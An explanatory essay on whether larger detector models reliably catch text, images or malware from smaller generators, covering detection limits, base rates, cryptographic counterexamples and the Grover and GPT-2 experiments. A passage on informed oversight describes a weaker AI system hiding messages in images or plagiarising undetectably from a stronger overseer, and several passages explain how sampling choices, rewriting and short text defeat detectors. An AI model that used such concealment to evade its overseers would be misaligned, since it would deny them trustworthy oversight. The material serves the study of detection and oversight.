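# Do larger detector models reliably catch the output of smaller generator models?

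## What detectors and generators are, and what "bigger" can mean

A generator is a model or program that produces text, images, speech, email or software. A detector is a model that labels such items, for example as human or machine-made, or as harmless or malicious. Universities run detectors on essays, mail providers on incoming messages and antivirus companies on files. Many people believe that a detector with more parameters or more computing power than the generator will reliably catch what the generator makes.

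The intuition that a larger model can catch a smaller one's output comes from how generators work. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by drawing words from its own predictions. Its output will lack any regularity it failed to learn. A small model might give a town 4,000 residents in one paragraph and 40,000 six paragraphs later. A larger model that has learned that such figures stay fixed within an article would assign the second figure a low probability, which is evidence that the text was generated. The same reasoning applies to a generated photograph whose shadows fall in two directions. The best-known support for the claim comes from an experiment with a fake-news generator named Grover. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) concluded from it that the best generators of machine-written disinformation are also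 its best detectors.

The intuition assumes there is a flaw to notice, though. A larger detector may well be better at noticing a flaw, but whether the flaw exists depends on the generator, and whether it appears in a particular item depends partly on the item's length. People also contradict themselves about population figures, so a detector that flags every such contradiction will flag some human writing too.

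### Four meanings of "bigger"

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and most people who call a model large mean that it has many of them. "Bigger" can also refer to training compute, the arithmetic used to set those numbers, or to running compute, the arithmetic used to check each item. A detector's operator can use more running compute by scoring an item several times, comparing it with rewritten versions, or, if it is a suspicious program, executing it in isolation and recording what happens. Finally, "bigger" can refer to the amount and variety of training data.

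These quantities often increase together, but not always. Zellers and colleagues built Grover in three sizes (124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters), using the same architecture as GPT-2, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2019. At equal parameter counts, Grover predicted news articles far better than GPT-2 did. The researchers tentatively attributed this to training data, since Grover had trained only on news and GPT-2 on all sorts of web pages. Two detectors of the same size could also perform differently because they were trained on different data.

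A mail provider must pay for the compute to check every message, including legitimate ones, while a spammer pays only to generate the messages it sends. A detector that would beat the generator on individual messages may therefore cost too much to use.

Studies of the claim differ in which of these quantities they vary. Mathematical results mostly limit the number of computing steps available to the detector. Experiments on text detectors mostly vary parameters, either of a classifier or of the language model whose probabilities the detector uses. Scaling studies of deepfake detectors also vary the amount and variety of training data, and studies of spam classifiers under attack give more compute to either the classifier or the attacker. When researchers train a generator to avoid detection, the main change is which side adapts last. Audits of commercial products and the records of deployed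 filters rarely isolate size because they compare whole systems.

### Detecting origin and detecting harm

Origin detection means deciding whether a machine made an item, as with AI-written essays and deepfakes. Harm detection means deciding whether an item does something unwanted, as with spam and malware, regardless of who or what made it. The size argument applies differently to each.

There is a hard limit on how accurately any detector can tell whether a human or a machine wrote a text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes it with two imaginary lotteries over all possible essays, one giving the probability that a human writer produces each essay and the other the probability that a machine does. An ideal detector that had both sets of probabilities would always pick the likelier source. It would still be wrong whenever the less likely source was the true one, and with equal numbers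 of human and machine essays, its error rate would be half the overlap between the lotteries. If the machine imitated human writing perfectly, the lotteries would overlap completely, and no detector, however large, could do better than a coin toss.

Actual generators do not imitate human writing perfectly, and the argument does not establish how close they come. Origin detection is also difficult because "machine-made" has no single meaning. Schnell's examples include a writer who uses an AI system only to correct grammar, another who takes an outline from the system but writes every sentence, and a third who rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. Whoever labels the training examples has to decide which of these count as machine-made. A bigger detector may reproduce those decisions more faithfully, even if a teacher or publisher would have decided differently.

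Malware cannot imitate harmless software completely. Ransomware has to encrypt someone's files, and a spam message has to lead the reader to whatever the sender is selling. So in principle there is always something to detect, however good the generator. In practice it can be hard to find. A phishing email may copy a bank's real email exactly except for one link, and a malicious program may do nothing until the inspection is over. A result about essays therefore does not carry over to malware, or the other way round, without further argument.

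Watermark checkers are a separate case because they test for a signal that the generator's maker deliberately added. Their success depends on the maker's cooperation and on the signal surviving later edits, and hardly at all on the checker's size. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form.

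### Kinds of detector and generator

In its simplest form, a detector is a function that returns 1 for machine-made text and 0 for human text. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines the task this way. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, but they differ in how they compute the score.

A trained detector is a classifier fitted to labelled examples of human and machine text. A zero-shot detector uses no labelled examples and relies on the probabilities a language model assigns to the text. The basic signal is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text and tends to be lower for machine text. The size of a zero-shot detector is therefore the size of that language model.

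Low perplexity is evidence of machine writing, but people also write predictable prose. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-made, and the essays that all seven flagged had markedly low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them.

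A generator is known to a detector if the detector trained on its outputs or can compute its probabilities, and unknown otherwise. Zellers and colleagues assumed an intermediate case, in which a platform has unlimited real news but only a few fakes from any particular adversary, because a newly created account has published almost nothing. Unknown generators are one source of distribution shift, a difference between the items a detector trained on and the items it is used on. A change in language is another source. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one widely downloaded detector, trained on English, flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh.

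An adaptive generator changes its output in response to a detector. It may be a model trained to lower the detector's score, or a student who rephrases an essay until the warning disappears. Which side adapts last matters, because a detector that anybody can query lets the generator keep revising its output, while a test on a fixed collection of old outputs gives the generator no chance to respond.

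If a large detector beats a small one, the cause may be its parameter count, broader training data, or earlier exposure to that generator. A detector that succeeds on long samples from a fixed generator also may not succeed on short samples or against one adapted to evade detection.

### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text.

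Scores from different detectors have no common scale. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a comparison in which, at the same threshold of 0.5, the detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts and Binoculars flagged none. Careful studies therefore set each detector's threshold to give a fixed false positive rate, often 1% or 5%, and then compare how much generated text each one catches.

Even a good pair of rates can produce poor alarms when target items are rare. Take a detector that catches 99% of machine-made items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and use it on 10,000 items of which 1%, or 100, are machine-made. It catches 99 of the 100. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 human items. Of its 198 alarms, exactly half are right. In general, with *p* for the share of machine-made items, *T* for the true positive rate and *F* for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

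*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If half the items were machine-made, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Schnell calculates this share for a weaker detector that catches 95% of machine-made essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. About 16% of its alarms are correct when 1% of essays are machine-made, and 95% are correct when half of them are.

The formula also shows that when machine-made items are rare, nearly all the value of a bigger detector would have to come from falsely accusing fewer people. In the 1% example, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% still leaves only about half of the alarms correct, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% makes 91% of them correct.

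Many studies summarise a detector with a single number, the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that it scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing models of different sizes because it needs no threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose a detector scores 90% of human texts below all machine texts, and the other 10%, perhaps the most formulaic, above all machine texts. Its AUC is 0.9, but to keep the false positive rate at 1%, its operator must set the threshold within that top 10%, where the detector catches no machine text.

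Real detectors come uncomfortably near this. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) found one with an AUC of 0.89 on a task where it caught less than 20% of machine text at a 1% false positive rate. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, measured both quantities for several detectors on text from four open models. Some of their results:

| Detector | Target text | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
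|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | Written directly by a model | 0.990 | 91.2% |
| Binoculars | Written directly by a model | 0.983 | 93.5% |
| RADAR | Model text, rewritten by the same model | 0.903 | 64.6% |
| FastDetectGPT | Human text, rewritten by a model | 0.874 | 30.8% |

FastDetectGPT has a higher AUC than Binoculars on directly written text, but Binoculars catches more of it. Between the last two rows, AUC falls by only 0.03, while the share of text caught falls by more than half. A gain in AUC from a larger detector therefore doesn't show that it catches more text at a threshold a school or newspaper could accept.

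A high AUC does not guarantee a sensible threshold. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a detector fine-tuned on Kazakh text reached an AUC of 0.998, and 0.984 on generators it had not been trained on, but its threshold was still wrong.

False positives are also easier to measure outside the laboratory than misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false positives on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. It could not estimate misses on recent essays because nobody had a record of which applicants had used AI. Firm true positive rates generally come from experiments in which the researchers produced the machine-generated items themselves, and so chose the generator, the prompts and the amount of editing.

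### The same claim in AI safety

Some proposals for training AI systems safely have a more capable overseer score the work of a less capable system, which learns to earn high scores. These proposals rely on a version of the size claim, that the more capable system will notice when the less capable one's work is bad. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the problem of informed oversight, and one of his examples is plagiarism. A system asked to draw an original picture can instead copy an existing one with a few changes, which requires looking at only one picture. To establish that the result is not a copy, the overseer may have to consider every picture there is, because even a more capable overseer may not know which one the system used. Christiano suggests letting the overseer see how the system arrived at its output, which is fairly easy if the system consulted the picture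 openly and much harder if it had memorised the picture in its parameters. Arbital's *Informed oversight* adds the case of cat pictures that may contain hidden messages. An overseer that cannot find the messages has to give every picture the same score. The entry also reduces the problem to one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. A weak system can apply such a function to an input that begins with 111, and a much stronger overseer, given only the output, has no practical way to tell how the input began.

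## Mathematical results on what extra compute can detect

### A limit for every detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much human and machine writing differ. It is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a human writes it and the probability that the machine does. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. It is the largest gap that any detector can achieve between its true and false positive rates. Schnell's error rate for an ideal detector, half the overlap, equals ½(1 − TV), the form that *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses.

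Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this gap into a limit on AUC. Since the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, they averaged the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates and obtained

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. These limits do not depend on the detector's parameters, training data or running time, so increasing them cannot raise the limits.

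More text can raise the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the TV of a single sample is the wrong measure when a detector can examine several samples from the same source, such as a Twitter account with many posts. For independent samples, the TV between collections from the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless the sources are identical.

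This can happen quickly. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%. The TV for one toss is 0.2, and the best guess about which coin produced it is wrong 40% of the time. After 100 tosses, guessing by the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. The TV between the two sequences is then about 0.96, and the limit on AUC has risen from 0.68 to above 0.99.

The number of samples needed is on the order of 1/TV². With coins that land heads 51% and 49% of the time, the TV for one toss is 0.02, a tenth of the earlier value, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 10,000 tosses. Unlike coin tosses, sentences in an essay depend on one another. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to this case and found that the required number of samples grows with the strength of the dependence.

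The two papers are compatible because the AUC limit still holds when TV is calculated for the whole collection of texts. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the single-sample conclusion pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of texts. Having more text to analyze helps a platform with an account's full history more than it helps a teacher with one essay. Detector size is not a factor in either case.

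### How a better model catches a weaker one

The coin example assumes that the detector knows both biases. An ideal detector of text would likewise need to know the probabilities of both the generator's text and human text. Nobody knows the human probabilities, but a large language model trained on human text approximates them, and a larger model can approximate them more closely.

Suppose the detector's operator can compute the probability *S*(*x*) that a small generator gives to a text *x*, and also has a larger model that predicts human text better and gives *x* probability *L*(*x*). The operator computes log(*L*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)) and treats a high value as evidence of human writing.

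On human text, the average of this log-ratio per token (a word or part of a word) is the gap between the two models' cross-entropies, which measure how badly each model predicts the text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities, as Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) point out in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*. If the small model has a perplexity of 12 on human text and the larger one has 10, the gap is log 1.2, or about 0.18 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Over 100 tokens this adds up to about 18 nats, so the larger model gives a typical human text a probability about 80 million times as high as the small model does.

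The average log-ratio over texts drawn from the small model cannot be positive. The average of *L*(*x*)/*S*(*x*) over these texts is the sum of *S*(*x*) · *L*(*x*)/*S*(*x*), which is the sum of *L*(*x*) and so at most 1. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the average log-ratio is at most log 1, which is 0. Therefore, no model of any size can predict the small model's output better, on average, than the small model itself does.

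Because the ratio averages at most 1 on generated texts, it can exceed 100 on at most 1% of them. An operator who flags every text with a ratio below 100 will therefore catch at least 99% of the generator's output, whichever larger model they use. The false positive rate has no such guarantee, because it depends on how much the log-ratio varies on human text. If, for illustration, it varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of one nat, then the log-ratio for 100 tokens of human text averages 18 with a standard deviation of 10, and about 9% of such texts fall below the threshold of 4.6 (the logarithm of 100). For 500 tokens, the average is 91 and the standard deviation is 22, and fewer than one human text in 10,000 falls below the threshold.

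Making the detector bigger brings diminishing returns. Varshney and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts human text than the true human probabilities would. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of generated text that an ideal detector misses shrinks exponentially with length, at a rate equal to the generator's KL divergence. A detector built on an imperfect model collects less evidence from human text than the ideal one, and the difference equals that model's own KL divergence. Suppose the true human probabilities had a perplexity of 8 (an invented figure) and the small generator had a perplexity of 12. The most evidence any detector could collect against the generator would be log(12/8), or 0.41 nats per token. A detector model with a perplexity of 10 would collect 0.18 nats per token, and one with a perplexity of 9 would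 collect 0.29.

As the generator improves, its output contains less evidence for any detector to use. If its perplexity fell to 8.1, at most 0.012 nats of evidence per token would remain. For a ten-token message, the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2), which *Uncertainty in Authorship* also uses, would then keep TV below 0.25. No detector could have an AUC above about 0.72 on these messages.

The argument holds only if the operator knows the generator's probabilities and nobody has altered its output. For text from any source *T*, the average log-ratio is the small model's divergence from *T* minus the larger model's, so it is positive whenever the larger model predicts the text better. If a student rewrites the small model's essay, the larger model may well predict the new version better, and the result will count as evidence of a human author. The same can happen if the generator ran with different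 sampling settings or with a prompt that the operator does not have. Zero-shot detectors do not have *S*(*x*) when the generator is unknown.

When the generator is known and its output is unaltered, the detector may not need a larger model. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that as a model generates a longer text, the logarithm of its perplexity on that text must approach the average entropy of its token distributions, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are. Only a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts have this property. A detector can therefore use the generator itself to compute both quantities and check whether they match.

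Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) built tests on this idea in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*. They proved that the probabilities of missing the model's text and of attributing someone else's text to it both fall exponentially with text length. Their proof allows each token to depend on all the tokens before it. It also covers an operator who can only sample from the generator. In most of their experiments, 1,000 samples worked nearly as well as the exact probabilities.

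The proof requires the other source to be distinguishable from the model. In the simplest version of the test, with independent tokens, human text of any length would be indistinguishable from the model's output if both had the same average surprisal under the model. When the sources are distinguishable, these tests succeed with a detector no larger than the generator because they use knowledge of the generator, not the extra parameters that the size claim credits.

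### Small generators that much larger detectors cannot catch

If one-way functions exist, cryptographic generators can defeat far larger detectors. One-way functions, which Arbital's oversight example uses, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, but much of modern encryption relies on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a much longer string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses.

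A pseudorandom generator that turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings. That is a negligible fraction of all million-bit strings, so the total variation distance between its output and real coin tosses is almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited time could catch it by trying every seed and checking whether the string comes out, but no real computer could get through 2²⁵⁶ seeds.

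"Feasible" here means that the detector's size grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed. A detector whose size is the tenth power of that length would be far larger than the generator, but for long enough seeds it would still do only negligibly better than guessing, even if it had the generator's complete code. The log-ratio test fails because the code is not enough to compute *S*(*x*), the probability that the generator produces a given string. A language model, however, computes the probability of each token as it writes, so anyone who has the model and knows the prompt and settings can compute *S*(*x*) for a text.

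Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the construction to neural networks in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. They assumed that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. They then proved that a generator network with a small, fixed number of layers can fool every discriminator, or detector network, of polynomial size and depth whose output does not change too abruptly with its input. Yet the generator's output is far from the distribution it is supposed to imitate. The researchers note that one might have expected a larger discriminator, still of polynomial size, to detect the difference.

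Ordinary language models use pseudorandomness too, because software draws their tokens. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected to the AUC limit on these grounds. A model that draws its tokens this way can produce only a tiny fraction of all texts, so its TV from human writing is close to 1, and the formula would allow almost perfect detection. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no feasible detector can exploit this difference, and proved that the original limit holds for polynomial-time detectors with only a negligible term added.

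The counterexample does not directly apply to language. The designer of a pseudorandom generator can exactly describe the fair coin tosses it imitates, but nobody can exactly describe the distribution of human writing, which a small language model has learned imperfectly from examples. The small model's errors, such as a town whose population changes between paragraphs, are not hidden by a one-way function, so another model that has learned the regularity they break can assign them a low probability.

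Writing one token at a time is a further obstacle for generator models. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, studied models that choose each token using only the text so far and a small private memory. They showed that such a model cannot faithfully reproduce the output of a pseudorandom generator, because it would have to continue the string correctly without the seed, which the visible part must not reveal. A small private memory helps little, since a model with no memory can imitate one with *k* bits by becoming roughly 2^*k* times as large. The result doesn't apply to models that have enough private memory, can use outside resources (for instance by running a program), or can insert tokens anywhere in a text.

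Computational hardness can also favour the detector. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". If factoring large numbers is as hard as most experts believe, a model that writes from left to right must fail on such prompts once the numbers are large enough. A detector far smaller than the generator can catch these wrong answers by multiplying the proposed factors.

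### How large a generator must be to fool a detector

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied what it takes to fool a detector with a fixed number of parameters, rather than all feasible detectors. In a GAN, the detector is a discriminator that trains against a generator. They considered a generator that memorises real examples and replays them at random. If the discriminator has *p* parameters, roughly *p*/ε² memorised examples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to keep its average scores on real and replayed items within ε of each other.

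For any one discriminator, the average score over a large random sample of real data is close to the average over all real data. A discriminator with *p* parameters can take only a limited number of meaningfully different forms, so with a large enough sample, the two averages are close for all of them at once. Training the discriminator on more real examples does not help it distinguish the sample from the full data, because it is limited by its capacity.

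The generator in the theorem is large. Against a discriminator with a million parameters and with ε set at 0.1, it needs about 100 million memorised examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling the discriminator's parameters doubles that number. The theorem therefore does not show that a small generator can fool a much larger detector, but it does not guarantee that the larger detector will succeed either.

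A detector could also catch this particular generator with less compute by keeping a record of past outputs and looking for repeats. With 100 million memorised examples, it could expect to see the first repeat after about 12,000 outputs. Without such a record, it is hard to tell why a discriminator's scores don't differ between real and generated data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the generator may be close to the real data, or the discriminators may be too weak to detect the difference.

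Cao and Vempala's main theorem extends this kind of result to language models. Their detectors see a prefix and the next *k* tokens and must decide whether those tokens come from the training data or from the model. They proved that, with a suitable network size, minimising the ordinary next-token loss produces a model whose output no detector up to a given size can distinguish from the training data with an advantage greater than ε.

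The proof uses a hypothetical detector to improve the generator. Suppose a detector's flag rate is higher by α on the model's continuations than on real ones. Multiplying the probability of every continuation it flags by e^−α, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, lowers the model's loss by at least α²/(4*k*) per token. A somewhat larger network containing the detector and the original model can make this adjustment. So if training a somewhat larger network no longer reduces the loss by that much, developers can conclude that no such detector exists without trying to find or build one.

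In this theorem, the generator is larger than the detector. The bound on its size is on the order of *k*²(ℓ + *k*)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the detector. For a window of *k* = 100 tokens and an advantage of ε = 0.1, the generator would be about 100 million times the size of the detector, again before constants. That size is sufficient, but a much smaller generator might also work. The bound on the generator's running time grows exponentially with the length of the window.

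Training must also come extremely close to the minimum loss. With the same window and advantage, the relevant reduction in loss is only 0.000025 nats per token, so a working detector could exist even when the loss curve looks flat. The theorem concerns imitation of the training data, but developers usually train chat models further, which moves their output away from that data.

The theorem does not guarantee that a generator can evade a larger detector. But its proof suggests that a detector's success may not last, because a developer with the detector can use it to build a better generator.

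### Why no detector can recognise every virus

Malware has to do something harmful, so total variation distance (TV) does not limit how well it can be detected in the same way. The limit on malware detection comes from the theory of computation. Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a perfect detector exists. One can then write a program that contains a copy of the detector and runs it on the program's own code. The program does nothing if the detector labels it a virus and spreads if the detector labels it harmless. The detector is wrong in both cases, so it cannot be perfect. This holds however large or fast the detector is. The result is related to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every other program will eventually stop, and to Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 theorem,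 which extends this limit to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

Cohen's theorem rules out only a detector that never makes mistakes. A detector that blocks every program not on an approved list stops every unlisted virus, but it also blocks a lot of harmless software. The theorem also allows a detector that is right about 99.9% of the files people actually receive.

The program in the proof has to run the whole detector before it acts, so it is also not a case of a small generator beating a large detector. A detector can find out whether a program will spread within its first million steps under given conditions by running it in isolation for a million steps. A program that first ran this detector would use up its million steps before it could spread. Extra running compute therefore helps detect behaviour that appears within a limited time. A real virus can evade such a test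 by waiting longer, or by waiting for conditions that the test does not reproduce.

### Applying the theorems to actual models

Most of these results are about worst cases or what happens as some quantity grows without limit. For example, the theorem about pseudorandom generators applies to all long enough seeds, but it doesn't give the number of parameters a detector would need to recognise text from a particular chatbot. The theorems also concern which detectors exist, not whether training can find them.

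Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish uniformly random bits from the output of a generator that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. The network failed, but a different one might have succeeded. Ruling that out by proof is very hard. The researchers showed that an unconditional proof that a generator fools even a quite restricted class of networks could settle long-standing open problems in complexity theory.

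Applying the AUC limit to an actual model requires the TV between its output and human writing, and computing that exactly would require the probability of every possible text. Sadasivan and colleagues first trained small networks on 20,000 artificial sequences of three tokens, a setting simple enough to compute TV exactly, and found that TV fell as the networks grew. They then compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human-written web pages. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each token's group. The estimated TV again fell as model size increased, at every text length they tried.

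Both results fit the view that smaller generators are easier to catch, but the GPT-2 estimates are weak evidence because sorting tokens into five groups discards most of the differences between texts. Apart from sampling error, the true TV is at least as large as the estimate, but it may not fall at the same rate as generators grow, or fall at all. Both experiments varied only the size of the generator, so they cannot show how much of the remaining difference a larger detector would find.

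## Experiments that vary the size of text generators and trained detectors

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues varied the size of both the generator and the detector, using their fake-news generator Grover in both roles.

### The Grover experiment

The researchers turned each of the three Grover models into a detector by adding an output layer that labels an article as human or machine-written. Each detector trained on 5,000 real news articles and 5,000 articles from the generator it would face. The test used another 8,000 articles, half of them machine-written, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the share of articles each detector labelled correctly.

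| Detector | 1.5B generator | 355M generator | 124M generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Grover 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Accuracy was at least 98.7% for detectors larger than the generator, 90% to 92% for detectors of the same size, and 71% to 80% for smaller detectors. For each pair of generator and detector, the researchers reported accuracy at the sampling setting where the detector had done worst in validation, so easy settings do not explain the high scores. Even at 98.7% accuracy, most of the articles a detector flags could be human-written if only 1% of a platform's articles were machine-written.

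Several features of the experiment favoured the detector. All the models had the same architecture and trained on the same 120 gigabytes of news. A detector the same size as the generator was also nearly the same model, because its starting weights came from the generator's training run, 100,000 steps before the end. A larger detector could not share a smaller generator's weights, but it still had the common training data and the 5,000 labelled examples. The larger Grovers also used more training compute, so the table does not separate the effect of compute from the effect of parameter count.

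The same experiment also tested detectors from outside the Grover family, and training on news improved detection more than nearly tripling the parameters did. Against the 124M Grover generator, the 355M version of GPT-2, which had not specialised in news, labelled 88.0% of articles correctly, while the 124M Grover detector labelled 90.0% correctly. The smaller Grover detector also beat the GPT-2 detector on the other two generators.

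The detector also needed enough training examples from the generator. With only a few articles from the 1.5B generator, its accuracy stayed near 50%. Filling the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller Grover raised accuracy to about 78%, still well below the 92% it reached with the full 5,000 examples from the 1.5B generator.

### Traces of truncated sampling

Zellers and colleagues attributed Grover's success at recognising its own articles to how generators choose words. A language model trains on human text but writes by continuing its own text. An odd word makes the next prediction less reliable, which leads to more odd words. When Grover sampled freely from its predictions, its articles had higher perplexity than human ones, and the gap grew as the articles went on.

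Developers limit this drift by truncating the predictions. In nucleus sampling, the model keeps only the most probable words that together account for a share *p* of the probability, such as 96%. Truncation leaves a different trace, because human writers sometimes use the excluded words and the generator never does. If each word a human writes has a 0.96 probability of falling within the top 96%, the chance that every word in a 100-word passage does so is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. For 500 words, it is about one in 700 million.

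To use this trace, a detector has to find where the generator's tail begins, and a model trained differently will place that point elsewhere. Zellers and colleagues thought this could explain why BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, did poorly. BERT-large scored 68.0% on the 1.5B generator, against 79.5% for a Grover of about the same size, even though the researchers had adapted BERT to news. Under this explanation, Grover does better because it is similar to the generator, whereas in the log-ratio argument the larger model does better because it predicts human text more accurately.

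*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people use words that truncation rules out. On average across five open models, about 8% of the tokens in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles fell outside the nucleus at *p* = 0.9, and 18% fell outside the model's ten most probable tokens. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on two numbers per text, which measured how predictable it was to a separate 2.7B model and how varied its phrases were. The average AUC was about 0.97. A classifier trained only on text from the 1.5B GPT-2 from 2019 averaged 0.949 on text from newer open models, within 0.002 of classifiers trained on those models.

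These results suggest that much of what a trained detector learns is the sampling rule, which generators of very different sizes share. Changing the rule can therefore weaken detection. For Qwen2-7B, a rule that discards only words below a fixed probability lowered the AUC by as much as 0.16 compared with nucleus sampling, although the effect on GPT-2 was mixed. The average AUC of 0.97 also overstates the classifiers' performance, since it includes settings that produce repetitive text. At the hardest setting, the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing.

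### A smaller detector of a different design

OpenAI's detection research partly contradicted the Grover result. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, built their best detector on RoBERTa, which learns by filling in masked words. Like BERT, RoBERTa reads text in both directions and is poorly suited to generating it. The detector had 356 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the largest GPT-2, but it correctly labelled about 95% of texts in tests against that model. RoBERTa detectors also consistently beat detectors built from GPT-2 models of equal capacity.

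The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results disagree. One used news and BERT, while the other used general web text and RoBERTa. The number of labelled examples may also matter, since Zellers and colleagues mention that Grover's accuracy rose from 92% to as much as 98% with more of them. But OpenAI's result shows that a detector can do well against a known generator without being larger than it or belonging to the same family.

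Solaiman and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and it detected generated text fairly well without using a language model. It was 74% accurate on the 1.5B GPT-2 when the generator sampled freely, and 93% accurate when the generator chose among its 40 most probable tokens at each step. On the 124M GPT-2 sampling freely, it was 88% accurate. Changing the sampling rule therefore affected accuracy more than making the generator twelve times smaller. The 1.5B GPT-2, used as a zero-shot detector, was only 83% to 85% accurate on text sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, which was worse than the logistic regression.

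The RoBERTa detector was just as sensitive to the sampling method. After training on the 1.5B GPT-2's output with the 40-token limit, it scored 99.1% on more text generated the same way and 50.2% on text that the same generator had sampled without restriction. After training on nucleus samples with varying values of *p*, it scored between 94.4% and 97.1% on all four sizes of GPT-2 with each of the three sampling methods.

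### Generators with up to 175 billion parameters

Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection*, extended the range of generators to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They trained RoBERTa-large, the 356M model, separately on each generator's output and tested it on more output from the same generator. Accuracy was 99.5% on the 124M GPT-2, 95.9% on the 1.5B GPT-2 and 92.8% on GPT-3, which has nearly 500 times as many parameters as the detector.

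Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points for each tenfold increase in the generator's parameters, but the error rate rose fourteenfold in total, from 0.5% to 7.2%. Some of the increase may have come from a shortage of training data, since the researchers had 40,000 GPT-3 texts to train on, while OpenAI had released 250,000 outputs of each GPT-2 model.

Larger detectors did better. Across 60 variations of generator and sampling method, the small version of the detector was 4.6 points less accurate on average. On text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with nucleus sampling, RoBERTa-large scored 95.9% and RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, scored 88.7%. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of size, because the researchers tuned their training settings on RoBERTa-large and reused them for the other detectors.

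### Text length

In these experiments, shortening the text did more harm than enlarging the generator. Pagnoni and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa-large on texts of different lengths from the 1.5B GPT-2:

| Sampling method | 256 tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 96.4% | 93.1% | 85.7% | 76.4% |
| Unrestricted | 96.0% | 94.4% | 87.9% | 76.7% |
| 40 most probable tokens | 97.9% | 98.8% | 96.8% | not given |

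With nucleus sampling, shortening the text from 256 tokens to 64, roughly the length of a long tweet, lowered detection scores by 10.7 points. Switching the generator from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-3 lowered them by 6.7. Text length had almost no effect when sampling was limited to the 40 most likely tokens, presumably because such heavy truncation leaves more evidence in each token.

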